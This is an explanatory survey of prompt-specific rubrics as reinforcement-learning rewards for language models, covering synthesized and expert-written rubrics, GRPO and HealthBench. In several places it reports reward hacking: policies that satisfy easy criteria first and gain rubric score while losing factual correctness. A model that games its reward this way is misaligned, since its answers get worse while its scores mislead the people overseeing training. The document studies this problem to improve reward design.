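# Rubrics written by language models and rubrics written by experts as training rewards

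## What a prompt-specific rubric is and how it becomes a reward

A prompt-specific rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one question. Developers of large language models use these rubrics in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, can write the rubric, or another language model can write it with far less human labour.

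Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Rubrics are meant for questions where nobody can write such a program, such as whether a patient should go to hospital tonight or whether a contract clause will hold up in court. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of those answers depends on several things at once, including factual correctness, completeness, relevance and safety. An older approach is to train a separate model on people's choices between pairs of answers and have it score each answer with a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the paper that popularised training on rubrics, that such models tend to reward surface features like length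 and formatting, and that they need many human comparisons.

The *prompt* is the user's question, together with any earlier conversation, and a *response* is one answer to it. The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *criterion* is a statement that is either true or false of a response, and its *weight* is a number that represents its importance. A *rubric* is the set of weighted criteria for one prompt; many papers call it a checklist. The *judge* is a second language model that reads the response and checks whether each criterion is true of it. A rubric is *synthesized* if a language model, called the *generator*, writes it, and *expert-written* if a person with domain knowledge writes the criteria or has full control over them.

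The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Most rubrics used for reward training are atomic.

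### From verdicts to a single number

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the judge's verdicts have to be combined. The usual rule is a weighted share:

reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of all weights)

In an invented example, a user asks, "I'm on warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner. A four-item rubric for this prompt might look like this, with a judge's verdicts on four responses, A to D.

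| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Names paracetamol as the usual substitute | 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| States which headaches need urgent care | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Avoids telling the user to stop warfarin | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | 10 in all | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

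Response A satisfies criteria worth 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.8. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

The fourth criterion describes an error but is worded positively, so a response earns points for avoiding the error. Gunjal and colleagues word the items they label pitfalls the same way. Other rubrics give errors a negative weight. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, a response that avoids the error earns the absolute value of that weight, so the effect is the same.

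In a weighted sum, points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. A response that tells the warfarin patient to go ahead with ibuprofen still earns 0.5 if it satisfies the other three criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that two criteria of equal weight add the same reward even if one requires clinical reasoning that the policy cannot reliably do and the other requires only a reminder to stay hydrated, so a policy that maximises reward will satisfy the easier criteria first.

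Instead of adding up verdicts on each criterion, a developer can give the judge the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional" in place of numerical weights, and ask for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation; their judge gives a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The developer doesn't have to tune weights by hand, and the judge can treat one grave failure as decisive, but the developer can no longer see which criterion lost the response points. A good impression on one criterion also tends to influence the judge's verdicts on the others, so *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, has the judge assess each criterion in a separate query.

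### What training does with the scores

Most of the rubric experiments described below use an algorithm by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its principle is comparison. For each prompt the policy writes several responses (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, eight in those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*), the judge scores all of them, and the algorithm then measures each against its own group:

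advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes this as relative performance within a group. For the warfarin prompt, the group average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so A and B receive advantages of about +1.2 and +0.8, and C and D receive the same values with a minus sign.

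Only differences between the responses therefore affect the update. All four responses avoid telling the patient to stop warfarin, so that criterion adds 0.2 to every reward and cancels out when the average is subtracted. None of the four mentions urgent care, so that criterion has no effect either, although it is arguably the one the policy most needs to learn. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes almost nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the responses were wrong.

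The absolute level of the rewards is also irrelevant. Doubling every reward in a group, or adding a constant to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. Two rubrics with different wording and different totals can therefore produce the same training, provided that the relative gaps between the responses' scores are the same.

A rubric can also omit a criterion that matters. Suppose response A correctly directs the patient to paracetamol but states a daily maximum twice as high as the safe one. No item in the rubric concerns the dose, so A earns the same 0.8 as it would with the correct dose. GRPO also assigns its advantage to the response as a whole. Because A is the best of its group, the update makes its wording more probable, including the wrong dose. Training can therefore improve or worsen a quality the rubric omits, depending on how that quality varies with the ones the rubric lists.

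Experiments suggest that a rubric reward can miss faults that no criterion penalizes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a standard rubric reward changed. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test moved the reward by only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, because no criterion forbade the test. Paraphrasing an answer moved it by about one point. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect after training. In their medical run with a strong judge, which used rubrics from a synthesized collection, the trained policy gained about one point on a seven-point scale for completeness but lost 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. In the rubrics they classified, about 90 per cent of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something. The ratings came from language models that graded without a rubric,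 not from doctors, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the missing penalties and the decline as only a correlation.

Missing criteria may not be the only problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a small policy's score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Keeping the wording of the training criteria but grouping them, so that a response earned points only if it met several together, recovered a third of that loss. Having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40 per cent. So the way points are added up does real damage by itself. More than half of the loss has other causes, and content that no criterion covers is an obvious candidate.

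Developers can fix an omission in a rubric only after they notice it. Models trained with Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, an early checklist method, opened with wordy preambles. When its developers noticed this, they added a criterion against excessive or off-topic content to every prompt, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) recounts.

### HealthBench, the main set of expert-written criteria

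Much of the evidence on who should write rubrics relies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each conversation ends with a user's message that a model must answer. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians with ties to 60 countries developed the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation. The subjects range from emergencies to lifestyle questions, and 85 per cent of the conversations are in English. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of topic found in real consultations.

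Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the total for all criteria that hold, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, gives the example of a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding and losing blood pressure. The response earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, missed 10 for an immediate call for help and 8 for specific dosing, and lost 10 for not sending the user to emergency care. That makes −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. The paper then raises any negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows what it describes as the official protocol, lets single conversations score below zero and limits only the final average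 to the range from 0 to 1. On a benchmark, this difference affects only how scores are reported. In GRPO it would also affect training, because if every response in a group were raised to zero, the policy could not learn from that group which responses were worse.

Besides criteria written for single conversations, HealthBench has 34 consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations and cover behaviour such as a clear emergency referral. Ravichandran and colleagues count 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations on which current models did badly.

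Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model usually applies them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the original judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases that several of them graded. Later papers have also used other judges. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive and replaced it with GPT-5 mini, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HealthBench scores are therefore hard to compare across papers, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

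Researchers use HealthBench both as a source of expert-written rubrics for training and as the test on which they compare trained policies. A policy trained on physicians' criteria is then tested in the same format, on questions from the same pool. If this biases the comparisons, it probably favors the expert-written rubrics.

### Three ways to compare rubrics

*Coverage* is the share of expert criteria that a synthesized rubric also contains. If physicians wrote ten criteria for a prompt and the synthesized rubric has counterparts for six, coverage is 60 per cent. Somebody has to decide what counts as a counterpart. For example, "recommends seeing a doctor" may or may not match "tells the user to call an ambulance in the first two sentences". Extra criteria in the synthesized rubric don't affect coverage, whether they are useful or silly. Rao and Callison-Burch and *Scoring Higher, Answering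 Worse* instead use "coverage" to mean the share of a rubric's points that a response earns.

*Rank agreement* measures how similarly two rubrics order the same responses, rather than comparing the rubrics' text. It is expressed as a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the share of response pairs that the rubrics order the same way minus the share they order differently. Spearman's rho correlates the responses' positions in the two rankings, so it gives more weight to large displacements. If one rubric ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree, so tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.8. Some disagreement comes from the judge model rather than the rubric. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models score research reports on 65 questions with identical expert-written criteria, the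 correlations between the judges' scores across questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.82.

*Preference accuracy* compares the scores with an outside standard, human preference. It is the percentage of response pairs in which the response people prefer receives the higher score. If that happens in 160 of 200 pairs, preference accuracy is 80 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

A rubric can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. A synthesized rubric that lacks half of the physicians' criteria may still rank the responses as the physicians' rubric does, if every response satisfies or every response fails each missing item. A rubric with nine of the ten criteria may rank them badly if the missing one is the warning about ibuprofen. Even a rubric that ranks the current responses correctly might not keep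 doing so, because the policy changes during training and its answers begin to differ in new ways. Whether it matters who writes the rubric may therefore depend on whether the rubric is used to describe what a good response contains, tell a better response from a worse one, or train a model.

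## How a language model writes a rubric for one question

To get synthesized rubrics, a developer writes one instruction, roughly "list yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to this question", and sends it to a language model with each question in the training set. Procedures differ mostly in what else the developer sends. Some developers add nothing. Others add several sample responses or a reference answer, which is a known good answer by an expert or a stronger model. A few recent procedures then revise the first draft of the rubric in further rounds.

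The choice of input text matters because a criterion can come only from that text or from what the generator retained from its own training. The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts the methods somewhat differently. It groups RLCF, the early checklist method, with methods that work from the instruction alone, although RLCF's main version also uses sample responses. It lists other generators that draw on academic review articles, court judgments or web documents. Developers can also supply a few seed criteria from experts.

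### The question alone

In TICK, a checklist method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, the generator is given only the user's instruction and breaks it up into yes-or-no questions. This suits instructions that spell out their own requirements. If a user asks for a character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs, one of the questions will check the paragraph limit. The warfarin patient's question states no such requirements, so the generator can include the warning about ibuprofen only if it has learned about ibuprofen and bleeding. Otherwise it will write something like "gives accurate information about drug interactions", and the judge will have to work out what is accurate.

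*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which introduced RLCF, notes that a checklist drawn from the instruction may do little more than repeat it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *RubricHub* that such criteria often become generic or fail to reflect what responses contain.

A language model's own rubrics can make it a considerably less accurate judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two responses in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It picked correctly in 55.6 per cent of pairs without a rubric, and in 42.9 per cent with rubrics it had written from the question alone. The second figure is below chance, so some of those criteria apparently favored the worse response, although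 ties may also have counted as errors.

A better-worded instruction may fix a vague rubric, but it can't supply facts that the generator lacks, and it doesn't show how responses to this question tend to go wrong.

### The question and a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues built their procedure around a reference answer, which supplies facts, and started from four design rules. A rubric should rest on expert knowledge or a good substitute for it. It should cover several aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and list common errors. It should give correctness more weight than style. Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can check it without domain knowledge.

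The reference answer is their substitute for the expert. GPT-4o received each medical question with its reference and an instruction to write 7 to 20 criteria, depending on the complexity of the question. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the same for science questions. Every criterion consists of a short title, a one-sentence description that opens with a label, and a weight:

- Essential (weight 5) is for facts and safety checks without which a response counts as invalid.
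- Important (3 or 4) is for key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional (1 or 2) is for helpful extras.
- Pitfall (−1 or −2) is for mistakes and omissions that are common on this question.

The generators wrote close to the minimum number of criteria. The released medical set has 20,166 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the science set is similar in size and has the same average. About 31 per cent of the medical criteria are Essential, 34 per cent Important, 22 per cent Optional and 13 per cent Pitfall. That is about one pitfall per question, which is few for a category meant to catch dangerous errors. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that good pitfalls are hard to synthesize because the generator has to predict how a model will fail, and a reference answer shows only what a good response looks like.

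Because Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be self-contained, the generator should name the scan rather than write "recommends the correct scan", which would leave the judge to work out which scan is correct. A weak judge can then grade a response by looking for the name, but this doesn't test whether the rubric names the right scan. The facts in the rubric are therefore only as good as the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues took their reference answers from existing collections of reasoning questions, and they say that an expert or a stronger language model may have written such an answer.

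Some reference answers are also too short to give the generator much guidance. In one published science example, the user asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and also asks about solubility constants and the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence identifying ethanol as the better solvent, so only one of the seven criteria can come from it. The generator took the other six from the question and what it had learned in training. One of these, labelled Important, is that a response should explain how immulcifiers change solubility. Because the rubric repeats the user's term, a response that corrects it needs a lenient judge to get credit for that criterion.

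### The bicarbonate question, criterion by criterion

Gunjal and colleagues' medical example is about a 50-year-old man with metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. He weighs 65 kg. His blood has a pH of 7.05, a carbon dioxide pressure of 15 mmHg, a bicarbonate level of 5 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre) and a "base deficit of −40". The user asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

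The reference answer starts by warning against overcorrection and saying that the base deficit indicates a significant disturbance. It then uses the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 to get 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. It says standard practice is to correct only part of the deficit at first, so it recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. It calls this "a prudent approach" in line with clinical guidelines, but doesn't name them.

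GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria. The table shows where each one came from and how it applies to two invented responses. Response X does the calculation and recommends 150 mEq over four hours, with no explanation. Response Y does the same calculation, discusses all the patient's values, interprets the base deficit, explains why doctors correct only part of it at first, and warns about correcting too fast. But Y recommends 200 mEq, followed by a new blood test. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues assigned to the four labels when they trained with weighted sums, instead of using the generator's own numbers.

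| Criterion (shortened) | Label, weight | Origin | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential, 1.0 | The formula in the reference | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential, 1.0 | The reference's recommendation | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important, 0.7 | The sentence on standard practice | no | yes |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | Important, 0.7 | The worked calculation | yes | yes |
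| Uses the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values | Important, 0.7 | Weight and pH: the reference; the other two: only the question | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional, 0.3 | The remark on the disturbance | no | yes |
| Warns about overcorrection | Pitfall, 0.9 | The opening warning | no | yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in all | | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Y wins comfortably, which seems right. It loses 0.19 only because its dose is 200 mEq instead of 150. Whether that penalty is reasonable depends on whether 200 mEq is a mistake, and the rubric gives no basis for deciding. The reference goes from the full amount of 780 mEq to 150, about 19 per cent, without a calculation or any explanation of why it shouldn't be 10 or 30 per cent. A dose of 150 mEq may be a sound choice, but the rubric makes it an Essential fact when the reference offers it as one prudent option.

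If the reference had mistakenly recommended 1,500 mEq and the generator hadn't caught the error, the criterion would require 1,500, and a judge that only checked for the number would reward answers that gave it. The instruction warns the generator that the reference may not be exhaustive, but not that it may contain errors.

The rubric also gives no credit for pointing out that the question states the base deficit as −40 while the reference answer calculates with +40 without explanation. The reference answer never mentions the carbon dioxide or bicarbonate values, so a strict judge would fail it on the fifth criterion and give it 0.87 on its own rubric. Most of the points also depend on accepting the user's premise that the patient should receive bicarbonate. A response that argued for a different treatment first would lose the dose criterion and probably the formula criterion too, even if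 its argument were sound.

The table shows the pitfall in a corrected form. The published criterion is that the response "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. That wording fits the generator's weight of −1, since a response that leaves out the risks loses a point, but it doesn't fit a weight of +0.9. Read literally with the positive weight, the criterion gives X points for leaving out the warning and gives Y none for including it. X then scores 0.68 and Y 0.64, which reverses their ranking. Gunjal and colleagues state that their pitfalls have positive wording, so they may have rewritten such items before training, but their generation prompt prescribes the negative form. Anyone who reuses the released rubrics should first check that each pitfall's wording matches the sign of its weight.

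### The question and sample responses

Sample responses show the generator how answers to the question differ. In RLCF, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters write responses of varying quality. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then lists the ways these responses could fail, turns these failures into yes-or-no requirements and gives each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. This procedure produced rubrics for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

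They also compared the results with checklists that the same generator wrote from the instruction alone. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they preferred the response-based checklist 56 per cent of the time and the other 38 per cent. In a blind assessment of 500 instructions, GPT-4o chose the response-based checklist 51 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent. The biggest gain in the manual check was in atomicity, or whether each item covers a single aspect, where the response-based checklists scored 90 and the others 68. The two assessments conflict on comprehensiveness. The response-based checklists scored higher in the manual check, by 82 to 74, but GPT-4o scored the others higher, by 69 to 65. It is therefore unclear whether sample responses help a generator write more comprehensive checklists or only cleaner items.

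The generator can't determine what is true from the four small models' responses alone. One user in the RLCF data asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist requires the text to explain the effects, flow logically, cover several effects, contain nothing irrelevant and be concise. None of these five items states an effect, so a fluent answer with invented effects could pass them all unless the judge knew the effects were false. If all four small models make the same mistake, their responses agree, and the generator has little basis for listing the mistake as a failure.

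RLCF uses programs to check some requirements because language models are unreliable at tasks such as counting letters. A model writes a short Python function for any item that code can check exactly, though the instruction for this step recommends declining about 95 per cent of the time. For example, a program can use character codes to check whether a text contains Arabic. The judge still checks whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can express that in many ways.

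When a checklist item has a program, the item's score is the average of the program's result, which is 0 or 100, and the judge's rating. This protects against checks that are exact but shallow. For example, when a user wanted a greeting in Spanish, the program gave 100 to a response that jumbled several languages, and the judge gave it 0. But averaging also reduces the program's influence when the program is right. A response that breaks a word limit still gets half marks on that item if the judge misses the violation. RLCF also adds a criterion against off-topic content to every checklist and gives it the maximum weight. This criterion covers tone as well, so it isn't atomic by the developers' own standard.

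*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator more specific guidance by showing it two responses and a label that marks one as preferred. The generator then writes criteria that explain the preference. These criteria are either hard rules, which are requirements in the user's prompt, or principles, which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning. One example prompt asks for a character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs. A generator trained on the paper's data wrote two hard rules for it, strong imagery and the paragraph limit, and five principles, including originality and focus. The livelier of the two responses broke the limit, and the judge chose the other one when using this rubric.

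The contrast should steer the generator away from criteria that both responses satisfy. Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics for consistency. They give the same model the finished rubric and the two responses, have it choose the better response according to the rubric, and discard the rubric if the choice contradicts the label.

This filter removes rubrics that favor the wrong response overall. It is a fairly weak test of individual criteria, though, because it accepts or rejects the whole list, so a useless or harmful criterion can remain if the others are good. The generator has also seen which response won. If that response happened to be longer, a criterion that rewards thorough detail would agree with the label.

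More importantly, the filter does not check whether the label is correct. Where the label is wrong, it keeps the rubrics that justify the mistake and discards the ones that would have exposed it. Liu and colleagues refer to human labels, but people supplied only some of the preferences. For some instruction-following prompts, programs determined which responses met the constraints. For the science and medical questions, two reward models ranked responses from several language models, and the top and bottom responses became the pair. A rubric written from such a pair can be easy to read and still encode the preferences of reward models that no doctor checked.

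### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues also start with sample responses, but they then revise the first draft of the rubric. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts from eight responses, four each from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a draft with 7.4 criteria on average. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. For instance, it might split "Gives a safe dose" into separate criteria for the amount, the time span and the follow-up test.

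Each new criterion must then pass two filters. The first discards any criterion that favors a response from Llama3-8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o, on the theory that it probably rewards worse responses. In the second, a language model rejects near-duplicates. The loop ends after 15 rejected proposals. By the third round, the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

A probability bound motivates these steps. Treat each criterion as a voter on which of two responses is better. Its edge, μ, measures how far its votes lean towards the truth, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a criterion that is always right. Let w stand for the weights and Σ for the matrix that records how much the voters' errors vary and how strongly they go together. In simplified form,

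chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

Adding criteria with a real edge increases the numerator and so lowers the bound, but errors that criteria share increase the denominator and raise it. If all criteria have the same weight, edge and error variance, and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, then n criteria are as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 criteria and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.9, so a rubric of 20 overlapping criteria can be less informative than one with two criteria whose errors are unrelated.

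Shen and colleagues therefore also adjust the weights. They estimate from unlabelled responses which criteria tend to produce the same verdicts, and reduce the weight of those criteria. This method, which they call whitening, needs no human labels, but it can't distinguish two criteria that agree because they repeat each other from two that agree because both are right.

The accuracy figures below come from two test sets, JudgeBench and PPE, which contains about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot responses. In each column, the same model wrote and applied the rubrics.

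| What the judge had | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from question and responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive rubric, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

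Most of the improvement over the poor question-only rubrics comes from showing the generator sample responses. Even so, an unrefined rubric written with responses is slightly worse than no rubric in three of the four columns. Only the recursive versions beat the judge without a rubric in all four. Responses may help on JudgeBench partly by serving as unofficial reference answers, because eight answers from strong models to a mathematics or science question will often include the correct one, which the generator can write into the rubric.

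The source of the sample responses also matters. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, judge accuracy on JudgeBench was 72.4 per cent with samples all from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.3 per cent with samples all from GPT-4o itself. Shen and colleagues think the generator benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have written better answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

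The splitting rule can't distinguish a criterion that many responses satisfy because it is too broad from one they satisfy because every competent answer must include it. If all eight responses tell the warfarin patient to avoid ibuprofen, the rule marks that warning as a candidate for splitting, even though it doesn't need to be split. The filter against weak-model preferences can also make mistakes. It assumes that GPT-4o's response is better than Llama's, so it would discard as misaligned a criterion that correctly penalizes GPT-4o for an error Llama avoided. Because the procedure uses GPT-4o as both the generator and the standard of quality, it is poorly suited to finding GPT-4o's own mistakes.

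### Merging drafts and raising the bar

Li and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on one model by using several. Their collection, RubricHub, has rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. In the first stage, models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each draft a rubric from the question, a response that serves as an anchor, and written principles. Under these principles, criteria should, for example, be clear, independent of one another and checkable from evidence in the response. In the second stage, a model merges the drafts, removes duplicates and settles conflicts.

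The third stage makes the rubric harder to satisfy. Li and colleagues select two responses that already score highly, and a model adds criteria for qualities in them that the merged rubric doesn't mention. In their example, a criterion that only checks whether code is correct is replaced by one about an edge case and the program's running time. The added criteria are meant to keep a strong policy from satisfying everything, since it learns nothing under GRPO when its responses all score the same. They seem to work, as Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

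They also make the rubrics long. One of the written principles limits a rubric to 25 criteria, but the average for medical and writing questions is above 30. Li and colleagues chose rubrics with only positive weights for training, so almost every added criterion is one more thing for a response to contain. A high-scoring response can also have qualities that aren't worth rewarding. The two model responses were selected by their scores on the earlier rubric, and if a fault in them didn't lower those scores, the third stage may turn the fault into a requirement.

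Merging helps when one generator includes something that another left out. Li and colleagues overstate this benefit when they describe the merged rubric as free of single-source bias. If several generators draft rubrics for the bicarbonate question from the same reference, each draft will probably require 150 mEq, and the merging model will get drafts that agree. If the generators work without the reference and disagree, the merging model has to pick a dose or drop the item. It has no better access to the right answer than they had, and it may well discard a correct objection that appears in only one draft.

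Later procedures add more quality control but have much the same limitation. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model split a criterion into parts that must all hold, then rate each part on seven properties, such as whether it is concrete, specific to the question and likely to mean the same thing to different judges. "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" would do well on all seven, but none of them measures whether the criterion is correct. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests rubrics against each other on synthetic pairs of responses and penalizes unnecessary criteria, which might at least shorten lists like RubricHub's. But a language model decides which response in a pair is better, and the paper acknowledges that the model may decide wrongly when it can't verify a response's quality, as with complex code.

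## How experts write rubrics, what it costs and how far they agree

A clinician who writes a rubric can add facts that neither the question nor a reference answer contains, and can tell whether a criterion is medically sound. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how clinicians write rubrics and what it costs. It studies Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that listens to a medical visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's electronic record. The rubrics are used to grade those entries. Nobody trained a model on the rubrics, but the study compares experts with a rubric generator on the same cases, and compares the experts with each other.

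### Two clinicians per case

Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Each case consisted of a transcript, the patient's history and the note as it stood when the recording began. A clinician read these and compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, marking the best and the worst, and then wrote the criteria and their weights. A second clinician independently repeated the process.

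The clinicians could start with an empty rubric or edit a starter rubric derived from the case materials, and they had full control over the final content. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already contained. The median rubric had five criteria, so the clinicians typically chose the subject of only three. All weights were positive. The judge rated how well a note satisfied each criterion from 0 to 1, instead of answering yes or no.

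Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it reproduced its author's own preference. The judge scored the author's best and worst notes three times each, and the rubric passed if

highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note

If the best note scores 84, 88 and 90 over three runs and the worst scores 61, 70 and 79, the rubric passes, because the worst note's highest score is below the best note's lowest. If the worst note had scored 85 instead of 79 in one run, the rubric would have failed, although the averages would still be about 15 points apart.

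This rule checks that a judge can reliably apply the author's preference, but not whether the preference is right. It also ignores every note between the best and the worst. An author can pass by writing criteria about whatever happens to separate those two notes. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), quotes a reviewer who felt that some cases came down to finding "a distinction without a difference".

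The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 of them passed. Shah and colleagues used 1,646, two per case from different clinicians. The 2,737 failures suggest that experts often need more than one attempt to turn a preference into criteria that a judge can apply. They don't show how often a clinician gave up on a case, because some may have been early drafts of rubrics that later passed.

Across the 1,646 rubrics, the median gap between the scores of the best and worst notes was about 83 points out of 100. The acceptance rule guarantees a gap, so only its size is informative. A gap that large means the worst note typically scored below 20. Most of the rubrics can therefore separate a good note from a very bad one, which is easier than ranking several decent ones.

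The clinicians found some judgments hard to write down, especially those about treatment plans, patients' emotions, and whether a remark was about the patient or the clinician. One reviewer found that rubrics for treatment plans tended to be very generic. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about criteria that a model writes from the question alone.

### How lawyers and finance professionals wrote PRBench

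In other projects, more people work on each rubric. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The 182 experts who wrote it passed a check of their résumés and an internal test. The lawyers hold a law degree, and the finance professionals have a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask. In about 30 per cent of the tasks, the expert developed the question over several turns of conversation with an open model.

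For each task, the expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the final answer, with 19,356 criteria across all tasks. The expert weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number from that level's range, such as 8 to 10 for the top level. Each criterion had to be correct, cover a single aspect, not overlap with the others and, as in Gunjal and colleagues' procedure, be self-contained. A second expert edited the draft and sent comments to the first. An automated check for rule violations followed, and reviewers read a random subset by hand.

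The negative criteria show what an expert can contribute. One penalizes an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. To write it, the expert has to foresee that specific mistake, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models do this badly when they write rubrics.

Experts also break the rule that each criterion should give the judge only one thing to check. One sample task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. One of its criteria, worth 10 points, requires the answer to state all four of the steps it lists, so an answer that states only three earns none of the points.

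The legal benchmark in *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure closer to reference-guided generation. Legal experts first wrote a reference answer to each question and then the rubric. Several experts drafted rubrics independently, and reviewers merged the drafts by hand. The developers then scored answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes and flagged any rubric that clearly favored a smaller model or hardly separated the three. A language model proposed repairs, which experts had to approve. Like Shen and colleagues' filter, this check has the weakness of assuming that the larger model answers better. Here a flag mostly leads to a review of the rubric, although the developers also dropped questions whose rubrics still separated the answers poorly.

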